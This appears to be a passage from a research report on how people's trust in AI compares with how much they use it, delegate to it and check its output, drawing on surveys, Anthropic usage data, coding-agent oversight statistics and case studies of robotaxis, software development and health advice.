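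The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and a doctor offered a 10-cent bonus in an online study has much less at stake than one treating a patient. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer is worth the effort of checking, so higher stakes might make people more careful. However, they also report that people without expertise rely on AI more as tasks become harder. Many of the most important decisions, such as whether to accept a medical treatment, are also difficult, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

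The advisers were also unusual, since developers don't normally instruct chatbots to defend a wrong answer four times in a row. And five short conversations in one sitting are weak evidence about people who have used the same chatbot for a year and know which subjects it handles badly.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the researchers assigned the tasks and didn't let participants check the advice. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Their students who received no feedback had no way to find out that the adviser was wrong, whereas someone at home can open another page or ask a friend. The laboratory results will apply most closely to people who could check but don't. Records of real conversations are better evidence of how common that is.

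## What records of use show about delegation and checking

More people use AI than two years ago, but the share of tasks they hand over has not grown steadily. Among conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the share in which people delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% by August 2025, then fell to 32% three months later. There is less evidence about checking. In one large collection of chatbot conversations, people questioned or disputed 29% of the answers they engaged with. Experienced users of a coding agent were less likely than newcomers to approve each action beforehand, but they interrupted the agent more often.

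The number of people who use AI, how much they delegate to it and how much they check its work can change independently. A student who starts asking a chatbot to explain her lecture notes adds to the number of users but delegates very little. A shop owner who used to have a chatbot correct his letters and now has it write them delegates more, though the number of users is the same. He may still check every letter before he sends it.

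### How many people use AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used AI chatbots, substantially more than in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. The share who used ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, rose from 34% to 44% in a year.

Pew changed its question between these surveys. Before 2026, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. Someone who had tried a chatbot once and given up could say yes, so the old wording should, if anything, have produced a higher figure than a question about current use. The change is therefore unlikely to explain the growth.

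Other polls also show growth, at different speeds. In Quinnipiac's polls, use of AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in under a year. In NORC's, daily personal use went only from 19% in August 2025 to 21% in November, a change small enough to be due to chance. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites Gallup figures showing that the share of US employees who use AI at work rose from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Pew found a similar share in 2026, when 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

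Most of this use involves little delegation. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common purpose in Pew's survey. A quarter or fewer use them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another one in ten aren't sure whether they do.

Adults who don't use chatbots cite lack of interest more often than distrust. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, more than said the same of privacy or accuracy, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Greater use doesn't always come with greater approval. Younger Americans use AI more than older ones, yet adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves.

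### How Anthropic measures handover

Surveys rarely measure how much of a task people give to AI. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of conversations with Claude. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), uses a sample of a million conversations from one week in November 2025. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model reads the conversations instead of a person and sorts them into five types.

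| Type | What the user does | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task and leaves it to finish, with little back-and-forth | Has it translate a lease | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reports back as needed | Has it write a program, then tells it about each error | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task together with Claude | Redrafts a speech with it, paragraph by paragraph | Augmentation |
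| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how mortgages work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on her own work | Asks it to look over her essay | Augmentation |

These classes describe how people divide the work, so they are a poor measure of trust. If someone asks Claude whether two medicines are safe to take together and believes the answer without checking it, the conversation counts as learning, a form of augmentation, though she has relied on Claude completely. Someone who has Claude translate a lease between two languages she reads well has automated the task, but she can check every line.

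Automation also differs from autonomy, the freedom a system has to make decisions, and Appel and colleagues rate autonomy separately. They point out that a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make. Claude has many decisions to make when asked to plan and build a website.

The Index covers only Anthropic's users, and about one in ten Americans or fewer use Claude, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product and uses its own model to label the conversations, which outsiders can't read to check the labels. However, it does publish the aggregated data, and some of the results contradict its expectations.

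OpenAI's ChatGPT has far more users, but the best-known study of how they use it is hard to compare with the Index. In a 2025 working paper, Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT requests into asking, doing and expressing. "Doing" could include both someone who has a chatbot write her whole speech and someone who works through every paragraph with it, two uses that Anthropic's classes try to separate.

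### Delegation rose, then fell back

Anthropic has published the following shares for conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. They don't add up to 100% because a few conversations fit none of the five types.

| When the conversations took place | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
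| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The August sample was the first in which automation exceeded augmentation. In their September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that people had grown more confident about delegating whole tasks. They also acknowledged that the mix of users might have changed. By November, augmentation was ahead again. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues thought new features, such as memory across conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. They still believed the underlying trend was towards automation, because its share in November was higher than in the first sample.

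Part of the change may come from the model used to classify the conversations. Anthropic sorted the August conversations with a newer Claude model than it had used for the previous edition. When Appel and colleagues sorted the same conversations with the older model, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November, when Anthropic changed the classifier again. A movement of two or three points between editions therefore means little, but the seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to explain this way.

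Anthropic (2026) found in the March 2026 edition that augmentation had increased slightly again by February, as more people asked Claude for explanations or for feedback on their work. But the average rating of how much autonomy people gave Claude also rose slightly, so two reasonable measures of delegation moved in opposite directions between the same two samples.

On this evidence, the share of conversations in which people delegate a whole task has not risen steadily. The total number of delegated tasks could still have grown if the number of conversations did. For example, if the share fell from 39% to 32% while conversations rose from 1,000 to 1,500, delegated tasks would rise from 390 to 480.

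New users also change the average level of delegation, even if existing users keep the same habits. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total on Claude.ai. Anthropic noticed an increase in simple factual questions, such as those about the weather or sports results, and more casual users signing up. Someone who asks for a football score isn't delegating much, and a few million such users would lower the average even if every established user delegated more.

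### Work that has left the chat window

People have also been moving some of their most delegated work out of the chat service. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which companies and developers use to connect their own software to Claude. The API figures also include much of the work done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. When a programmer who used to paste code into the chat window lets the agent edit her files instead, she delegates more, but the chat statistics no longer include that work.

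API traffic is much more automated than chat. In the September 2025 report, automation made up 77% of API use, compared with about half on Claude.ai. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of chat conversations. But the automated share of API traffic did not rise steadily either, and Anthropic found that it had dropped sharply by February 2026.

The contrast with chat is probably smaller than these figures imply. Anthropic can follow a Claude.ai conversation from beginning to end, but API requests arrive with nothing to connect them, so each record contains one request and one reply. If a person and a program exchange ten messages through the API, the classifier may receive ten short tasks with no back-and-forth, which is close to the definition of a directive conversation.

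Automated business traffic is also weak evidence of trust. A manager who has Claude sort emails or process invoices may have staff check the results, and the customers had no say in the decision. Companies have not reserved automation for the work Claude does most reliably. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at 49% of tasks in the API records and 67% of those in chat. Appel and colleagues think chat may do better because users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes.

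Which product people use seems to affect how much they hand over, even when the task is the same. In the June 2026 edition of its report, Anthropic compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with its other services. When people wanted a blog post or an article, the median conversation in the chat window or in Cowork, a related product for longer tasks, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single message from the user. Claude Code sessions also averaged 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of autonomy, and Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of that difference to people delegating more within the same kinds of task.

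More capable models do not explain the whole gap, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among people using the same class of model. But people choose which product to use, and those who write blog posts with a coding agent are probably more comfortable with delegation to begin with. Moving everyone else to the agent might therefore have a smaller effect.

### Who delegates more

In 2025 Anthropic suspected that people would automate more as they gained experience with Claude, but in March 2026 it reported the reverse on Claude.ai. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude, and much less likely to give it a directive. Their conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, or three to four points after Anthropic adjusted for differences in tasks and other factors.

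These people may have learned that collaboration gets better results. They may also have been different from the start, since early users tend to be technical and those who were disappointed had already left. Either way, a person can use AI for longer and get more out of it without handing over more of each task.

Delegation also varies between countries. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low use of Claude per head, such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria, were more likely to delegate complete tasks to it, even after accounting for differences in the tasks. People in emerging economies also report more trust in AI than people in rich countries, and this behaviour suggests that their answers partly reflect real trust. However, early users of Claude in poorer countries are often technical people with a particular use in mind, so they may be very different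 from the people surveyed.

Usage records alone can't show what these people believe, so Anthropic began surveying users in April 2026 for the June report. It linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their sessions, sampling up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluding anyone with fewer than five.

People who automated a larger share of their sessions thought AI could do more of their work and expected it to do more within a year. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay and their chances of finding a new job. Researchers can rarely compare what people say about AI with what the same people do, as they could here. But the questions were about AI's abilities and its effect on work, not about trust, and a person can believe that AI could do most of her job without trusting it with her clients.

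As with trust and use, delegation and optimism could each lead to the other, or enthusiasm for AI could produce both. Anthropic found much the same relationship between automation and optimism after allowing for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

The sample was also unrepresentative. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The share of sessions that women automated was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after adjusting for occupation. A sample with as many women as men would therefore probably have shown less delegation.

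### Checking inside the conversation

The best-known figure on checking comes from the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, in which 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The figure doesn't measure how often they did this. It could include both a bookkeeper who let one summary in a hundred through unchecked and a colleague who never checks anything. It also doesn't distinguish between a contract and something few people would bother to check, such as an invitation to an office party.

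*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 user replies to chatbot messages. Some came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that people had posted publicly. The rest came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share for research.

A language model labelled each reply. It counted a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, for example with "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction. If the user carried on without doing either, it counted the reply as accepting. Biswas and Lin left out replies that did not engage with a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644. Of these, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

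Users probably question a smaller share of all the answers they receive. Checks and challenges make up about 22% of all replies in the collection, including those that Biswas and Lin left out. The study also omits answers that got no reply, such as when someone asks how long to boil an egg and follows the answer without questioning it.

On the other hand, the records miss any checking that people do elsewhere. A user may open an official website, find that the chatbot was right and continue the conversation. The study counts her as accepting, because her next message looks like one from someone who never checked. These records therefore cannot show whether people check more or less than 28.7% of the time.

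Asking a chatbot a question such as "Are you sure?" can also be a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system that gave the answer. A link to a source would usually be more useful, but only 1.3% of the chatbots' answers contained a written-out web address. Software classified nearly a third of the answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, though correcting for errors found in a manual check brought the share closer to a fifth. Some users may have seen more sources than these figures suggest, because the saved text did not always keep those shown on screen.

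When a chatbot hedged its answer, the odds that the user would ask for evidence instead of accepting it were only about 10% higher than when it did not. If chatbots hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong, users are mostly ignoring a useful warning. But Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were correct, so the hedges may have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers at least 71% of the time. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%), perhaps because broken code is easier to notice than a dull paragraph. Users were also more likely to challenge an answer if they had just challenged the previous one, but most of this pattern came from differences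 between conversations, so a single mistake doesn't seem to make people much more suspicious of what follows.

All these numbers depend on how well the language model labelled the replies. One person reviewed a sample of its labels and agreed with 89% of the 200 for checking and 92% of the 200 for challenging. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed. The collections also aren't a random sample of conversations, and people who post a conversation publicly may do so because they caught the chatbot in a mistake.

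### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

People can check an agent before it acts, while it works or after it has finished. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the first two kinds of check in Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. At the time of the study, in late 2025 and early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically.

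New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. In a YouGov survey, by contrast, 68% of Americans ruled out letting AI act for them unless they reviewed each action. But the users in the session records were mostly writing software, where they can often undo a mistake.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong.

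That is plausible, but the higher rate of interruption does not prove that experienced users supervise as closely as beginners. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, so she has less need to interrupt it than a user who has given up those approvals and can stop it only by interrupting. To compare how closely they supervise, we would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each caught.

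Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already got enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply information or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

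The comparison between new and experienced users has the same weakness as the one on Claude.ai. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users evidently liked the product. Many beginners never get that far, so the comparison can't show that an average beginner would approve more automatically if she kept going.

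The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic observed that the growth was smooth and did not jump when it released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious projects.

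Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the success rate is accurate, this looks like good calibration, since the employees supervised less as the agent became more reliable. But Anthropic builds the agent, and its employees may understand the agent's weaknesses better than its customers do.

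The agent sometimes starts the check itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Most often it asked the user to choose between possible approaches, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before it acted. A user can therefore stay involved without watching closely, but only when the agent asks, and it won't ask when it is confident and wrong.

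Anthropic also studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The share of actions with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to find. These figures are Claude's estimates, and they don't include any review that takes place after the agent has finished.

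Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving nearly every request, and that in August the company stopped requiring approval of each action by default on several subscription plans. Users may have given some of those approvals out of habit. Since the change, a session without approvals is also harder to interpret, because the user may have chosen to let the agent run or may never have opened the settings.

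## Driverless taxis, software development and health advice: trust and use side by side

Recent figures cover both trust in AI and use of it for driverless taxis, software development and health advice, and use has grown quickly in all three. Few American drivers say they would trust a self-driving car. Software developers' trust in AI's accuracy fell by ten points between 2024 and 2025, while more of them used it. A majority of people who have asked a chatbot for health advice trust it, compared with a minority of those who haven't. Trust seems to reflect AI's mistakes only among developers, who have the best chance of finding out when it is wrong.

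### Driverless taxis

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, regularly asks US drivers about riding in self-driving vehicles. In 2025, 13% said they would trust the vehicle, 61% said they would be afraid and 26% were unsure, according to *AAA*, a summary of the results by the radio station KQAK. A year earlier, 9% said they would trust the vehicle, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

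Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by spring 2026, in about ten US cities, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November, Sacra, which collects data for investors, still gave the figure as more than 500,000, although Waymo had expanded to 14 cities. Growth may have slowed since the spring, or Waymo may not have published a newer number.

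The survey and the ride count cover different people. AAA surveys drivers across the country, and one of its spokesmen says most of them have never seen a driverless car. Waymo counts rides in a few cities, and someone who commutes by Waymo adds ten rides a week.

Waymo could therefore have grown this much without changing anyone's mind. The United States has more than 200 million licensed drivers, so the willing 13% number at least 26 million. Even if each of the 500,000 weekly rides carried a different person, the riders would equal only about a fiftieth of that group. Most of these willing drivers live where Waymo doesn't operate, but the cities it serves probably have enough of them. If those cities had 20 million drivers, 13% would be 2.6 million, about five times the number of weekly rides. The number of cars and the rules in each city probably limit Waymo's growth more than public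 fear does. According to Claims Journal, the company can sometimes begin paid rides within months of mapping a city, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis.

Some riders may have been nervous before their first trip and relaxed after it. In AAA Oregon/Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, AAA spokesman Matthew Conde predicts that some fears may quickly subside as people gain personal experience. AAA's 2019 survey offers indirect support. Drivers whose cars had features such as lane-keeping or automatic emergency braking were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars (Insurance Journal, 2019). But people who like technology are more likely to buy such cars, and these features still require a driver. A better test would be to survey people in a city before Waymo arrives and again a year later, then compare those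 who rode with those who didn't.

People who have ridden in driverless taxis can't account for all of the rise in trust from 9% to 13%. Four percent of US drivers is at least eight million people, but Waymo had given no more than about five million rides by the end of 2024, many to repeat customers. News coverage, friends' stories or sampling error must explain the rest.

News probably also explains the earlier rise in fear, since very few drivers could have become afraid by riding in a driverless car. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then dipped to 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. AAA pointed to several well-publicised incidents involving the technology.

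Comparisons over a longer period are doubtful. Trust appears to have fallen since 2017, when 19% of drivers would have trusted a self-driving vehicle, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). But only 4% were unsure that year, compared with 26% in 2025, which suggests that AAA changed the answers it offered or how it presented them.

Taking a driverless taxi is stronger evidence of trust than asking a chatbot a question. The passenger hands over control completely, a mistake could kill her, and she can usually call a taxi with a human driver instead. However, she delegates only one trip, to a destination she has chosen, in a regulated service. In September, Waymo (2026) wrote that its system goes through a formal safety review before it drives on public roads. A passenger may trust the company or the regulator without having any view about AI.

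People may also be willing to ride in a robotaxi despite being afraid. AAA found that 53% of drivers would not choose to ride in one, eDriving reported. If that figure covers all the drivers in the survey, at least 8% were afraid of self-driving vehicles but did not rule out riding in a robotaxi. The 13% who would trust a self-driving vehicle are therefore a poor estimate of how many people might use one.

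### Software development

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys tens of thousands of developers each year. It recruits these volunteers mainly through its site, blog and mailing list. The table combines Stack Overflow's own figures with figures reported by several news outlets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
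| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% | 33% | Different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of AI output | 31% | 46% | Different question |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |

The first two figures for use come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The third follows from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, which reports that 17% did not use AI tools in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow also changed this question, asking about AI in the development process until 2025 and about AI in a person's role at work in 2026. The small rise in the last year may therefore not be real, but the question did not change during the larger rise before it. The trust figures come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust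 is slipping*, and the distrust figures come from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

In 2026, Stack Overflow asked developers when they trusted AI's output at work, rather than how much they trusted its accuracy. Forty-eight percent trusted it when they could easily verify it. Sixteen percent trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and another 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Seven percent trusted it even for important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks.

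Stack Overflow (2026) adds up the first four groups and reports that 87% had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is misleading. A developer who trusts code only after testing it could truthfully have said in 2025 that she distrusted AI's accuracy. Because she checks, Mayer and colleagues would hardly call her attitude trust. Only 0.5% answered that they were unsure or did not use AI, so the new question also seems to have gone almost entirely to people who use it. Favourable views of AI tools rose by just two points over the same year, which makes a near tripling of trust hard to believe.

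### Did developers lose trust because they saw more errors?

The fall between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence of a real change. Stack Overflow has suggested that a new neutral option in 2025 shifted some of the answers, but a neutral option should reduce both trust and distrust, and distrust rose by 15 points. The 2024 survey must also have allowed some form of neutral answer, because 26% of respondents neither trusted nor distrusted AI.

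Developers' complaints suggest that errors were a large part of the reason. Many objected to code that was "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found debugging AI-generated code time-consuming, according to The AI Economy's *Developers Are Embracing AI*. Nearly correct code can be worse than code that plainly fails, because the developer has to work out where it goes wrong.

The most experienced developers typically distrust AI the most, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). In a 2026 survey by the software company JetBrains, reported in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Part of that gap must come from the more experienced developers writing better code themselves. They may also be better at spotting AI's mistakes.

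But trust also fell among people who were still learning to program, from 49% to 37%, and long experience can't explain that drop. Even a beginner can see that a program has crashed, and Stack Overflow thinks students became more sceptical as they met inaccurate, incomplete or confusing answers.

In 2025, 49% of developers who used AI daily trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users, so trust does not simply fall as use rises. Developers who find AI reliable for their kind of work have good reason to use it every day, while those who keep finding mistakes use it less.

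New users could also have lowered average trust. Suppose that 62 of every 100 developers use AI and half of them trust it. The next year another 17 start, perhaps because their employers expect it, and only a fifth of these newcomers trust it. Trust among users would fall from 50% to about 44%, though nobody had changed their mind. That fall is large, but smaller than the ten-point fall that Stack Overflow measured.

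Developers may also have started giving AI harder work. In 2025, 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI agents, and in a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% did. A developer who used to ask for one function and now asks for a whole feature may see more failures even if the model has improved.

Stack Overflow's sample may exaggerate developers' scepticism about AI. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who are happiest with AI least need a site where humans answer questions, so they may be the least likely to see its survey.

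Developers probably came to trust AI less partly because they had learned more about its errors. It is harder to say whether their trust is now better calibrated, because the survey did not measure how often the output was right. Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Libnanews' *Developers* describes an experiment from early 2025 in which the research organisation METR studied 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The tools are now out of date, and the experiment measured speed, not accuracy, but it does show that regular feedback on whether code works doesn't guarantee an accurate view of the tool that wrote it.

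### How much code do developers check?

Developers can test AI-generated code, but many don't always do so. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% therefore neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Sonar has an interest in this finding, and "always" is a demanding standard, since a developer who skips the check on a throwaway prototype isn't being careless.

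Developers do seem to limit AI by task. Stack Overflow found that 67% of developers who use AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, and 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. They rely on it most where they can recognise a mistake and it won't immediately harm customers. But Sonar's respondents were less cautious, with 58% using AI in work on services critical to their organisations.

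The checking also takes time. In JetBrains' survey, 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. Developers who have to review more code than they can read carefully may start to approve it out of habit, as many users of coding agents seem to do.

Heavy reliance on AI might also make developers worse at checking code. In an experiment reported by Libnanews, 52 engineers, mostly juniors, used a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, while those without one averaged 67%. The experiment was a single short session, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill. But developers who understand less of the code they have just produced will probably find its faults harder to see.

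### Health advice

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (29% for physical health and 16% for mental health). Far more had asked a professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). In May, KFF (2026) ran a second poll and found that 29% used AI for health at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier.

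Among people who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%.

The physical health figures imply that about 20% of all adults had used AI and trusted it, while 9% had used it with little or no trust. Another 13% trusted it but had not used it, and the remaining 58% had neither used nor trusted it. As in NORC's survey on AI in general, most people who distrust it don't use it. Users have reservations too. Although 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about their physical health, only 19% were very satisfied.

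Many users treat the chatbot's answer as a first opinion, much as most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted a human alongside an AI that read their scans. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other professional about it, as did 42% of those who asked about their mental health. Young people were less likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health, and more than half of those users (21% of the age group) had not seen a doctor afterwards.

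Someone who asks a chatbot about her health and then doesn't see a doctor may not have acted on its answer alone. She may have asked what a word in her test results meant, or been told to rest and drink water, which she would have done anyway. The riskier cases are probably among the 16% of adults who used AI to help them decide whether to seek medical care. If the chatbot wrongly tells one of them that she can wait, and she does, she misses the appointment at which a doctor might have caught the mistake.

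Cost and access help explain why people might use a chatbot they don't fully trust. Nineteen percent of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Thirty-eight percent of users under 30 cited the lack of a provider or appointment, and about a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to ask AI about their mental health (30% compared with 14%). Someone who can't afford a doctor may reasonably consult a chatbot she thinks is right only most of the time, because otherwise she would have to use a search engine or guess.

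Convenience was a more common reason, however. Sixty-five percent said a major reason was that they wanted quick information or support, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Only 18% said a major reason was that AI's information was as reliable as a provider's, and for about a third this was not even a minor reason. These people found a chatbot worth asking without needing to believe it was as good as a doctor. KFF's published results don't show whether people who cited cost trusted the answers less than other users did, so a link between poor access and using AI without trusting it is plausible but unproven.

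People also share medical information with AI despite worrying about privacy. Forty-one percent of those who used AI for health advice had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. They may have decided that an explanation of their results was worth the risk.

### How errors come to light

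The three cases differ in whether people can notice an error, how much harm it does and who suffers from it.

| | Driverless taxi | AI-written code | Health advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user notice an error? | Yes, if the car brakes or turns badly; no, if it is slightly more likely to crash | Often, by running the code | Rarely, without a professional |
| How bad can it be? | Injury or death | From a wasted hour to a data leak | From needless worry to a missed illness |
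| Who suffers? | The passenger and other road users | The developer, her employer and their customers | The person who asked, or someone in her care |

A passenger in a driverless taxi learns little about its safety from her own rides. Suppose the car has a serious crash once in every million rides. Someone who rides every day for ten years takes about 3,650 rides and will almost certainly never be in such a crash. If the risk were ten times higher, she would still have about a 96% chance of avoiding one. She can judge from her rides whether the car drives smoothly, but she needs statistics from millions of journeys to learn how dangerous it is. Cyclists and pedestrians share the risk without having chosen it, and children may too. In Nashville, Waymo lets teenagers aged 13 to 17 hail a car if they link their account to a parent's, so the parent's trust may matter more than the passenger's.

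Developers learn faster because they see errors often, and the errors usually do little harm. When a program crashes on its first run, the developer loses a few minutes and learns something about the tool. But security flaws and other faults that don't stop the program from working may stay hidden for months, and the customers they harm usually can't tell who or what wrote the code.

Health advice gives the least reliable feedback. Most coughs clear up by themselves, so if a chatbot tells someone not to worry, she will probably recover whether or not it assessed her properly, and she may give it the credit. If the cough was an early sign of something serious, she may find out much later and never connect the diagnosis with the conversation. In KFF's May poll, 56% of those who used AI for health were confident that they could tell true information from false (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly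 using AI bots*, 2026), but few of them would have had a way to test that confidence.

The evidence that trust follows experience is strongest in software development. Daily users of AI trust it more than weekly users do, but veteran developers trust it less than beginners do. Experience seems to have made developers' trust depend more on whether they can check the result, rather than simply raising or lowering it. Hardly anyone has ridden in a driverless car, so the general public's trust in them does not follow experience. Riders' own trust may well have grown, but ride counts can't show whether it has.

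In health, users are almost four times as likely as non-users to trust AI, the widest gap of the three areas. As with AI in general, this may partly be because people who already trusted it were more willing to ask. Most other users could judge only whether the answer was quick, clear and reassuring. Those who went on to see a doctor could compare the two opinions, so a pollster could ask them whether the doctor had agreed with the chatbot. If those whose doctor disagreed trusted AI no less than those whose doctor agreed, their trust would have little to do with its accuracy.

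## Why limited trust does not stop the handover

People can benefit from giving a task to an AI system that they expect to make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are easy to catch or do little harm. This explains much of why people hand tasks to AI despite limited trust. But some people use AI because they have no better option or because their employer expects it, and many use it while believing that it will make society worse. Most people who have no trust in AI at all, however, never use it.

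### A simple model of delegation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Maria has to summarise a long report for her office. Writing the summary herself would take 60 minutes. An AI system can draft it in seconds, and she would need 15 minutes to check the draft against the report. If she finds an error, she discards the draft and writes the summary herself.

Let w be the cost of doing the task oneself, c the cost of checking the AI's output and p the probability that the output is right. If Maria always checks and never misses an error, delegating costs her on average

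c + (1 − p)w

She spends c every time, and w only when the draft is wrong. Delegating therefore takes less time on average than doing the task herself whenever p is greater than c/w. For Maria, c/w is 15/60, so using a tool that is right only a quarter of the time takes as long on average as doing the task herself. If the tool is right 80% of the time, she spends 27 minutes on average instead of 60.

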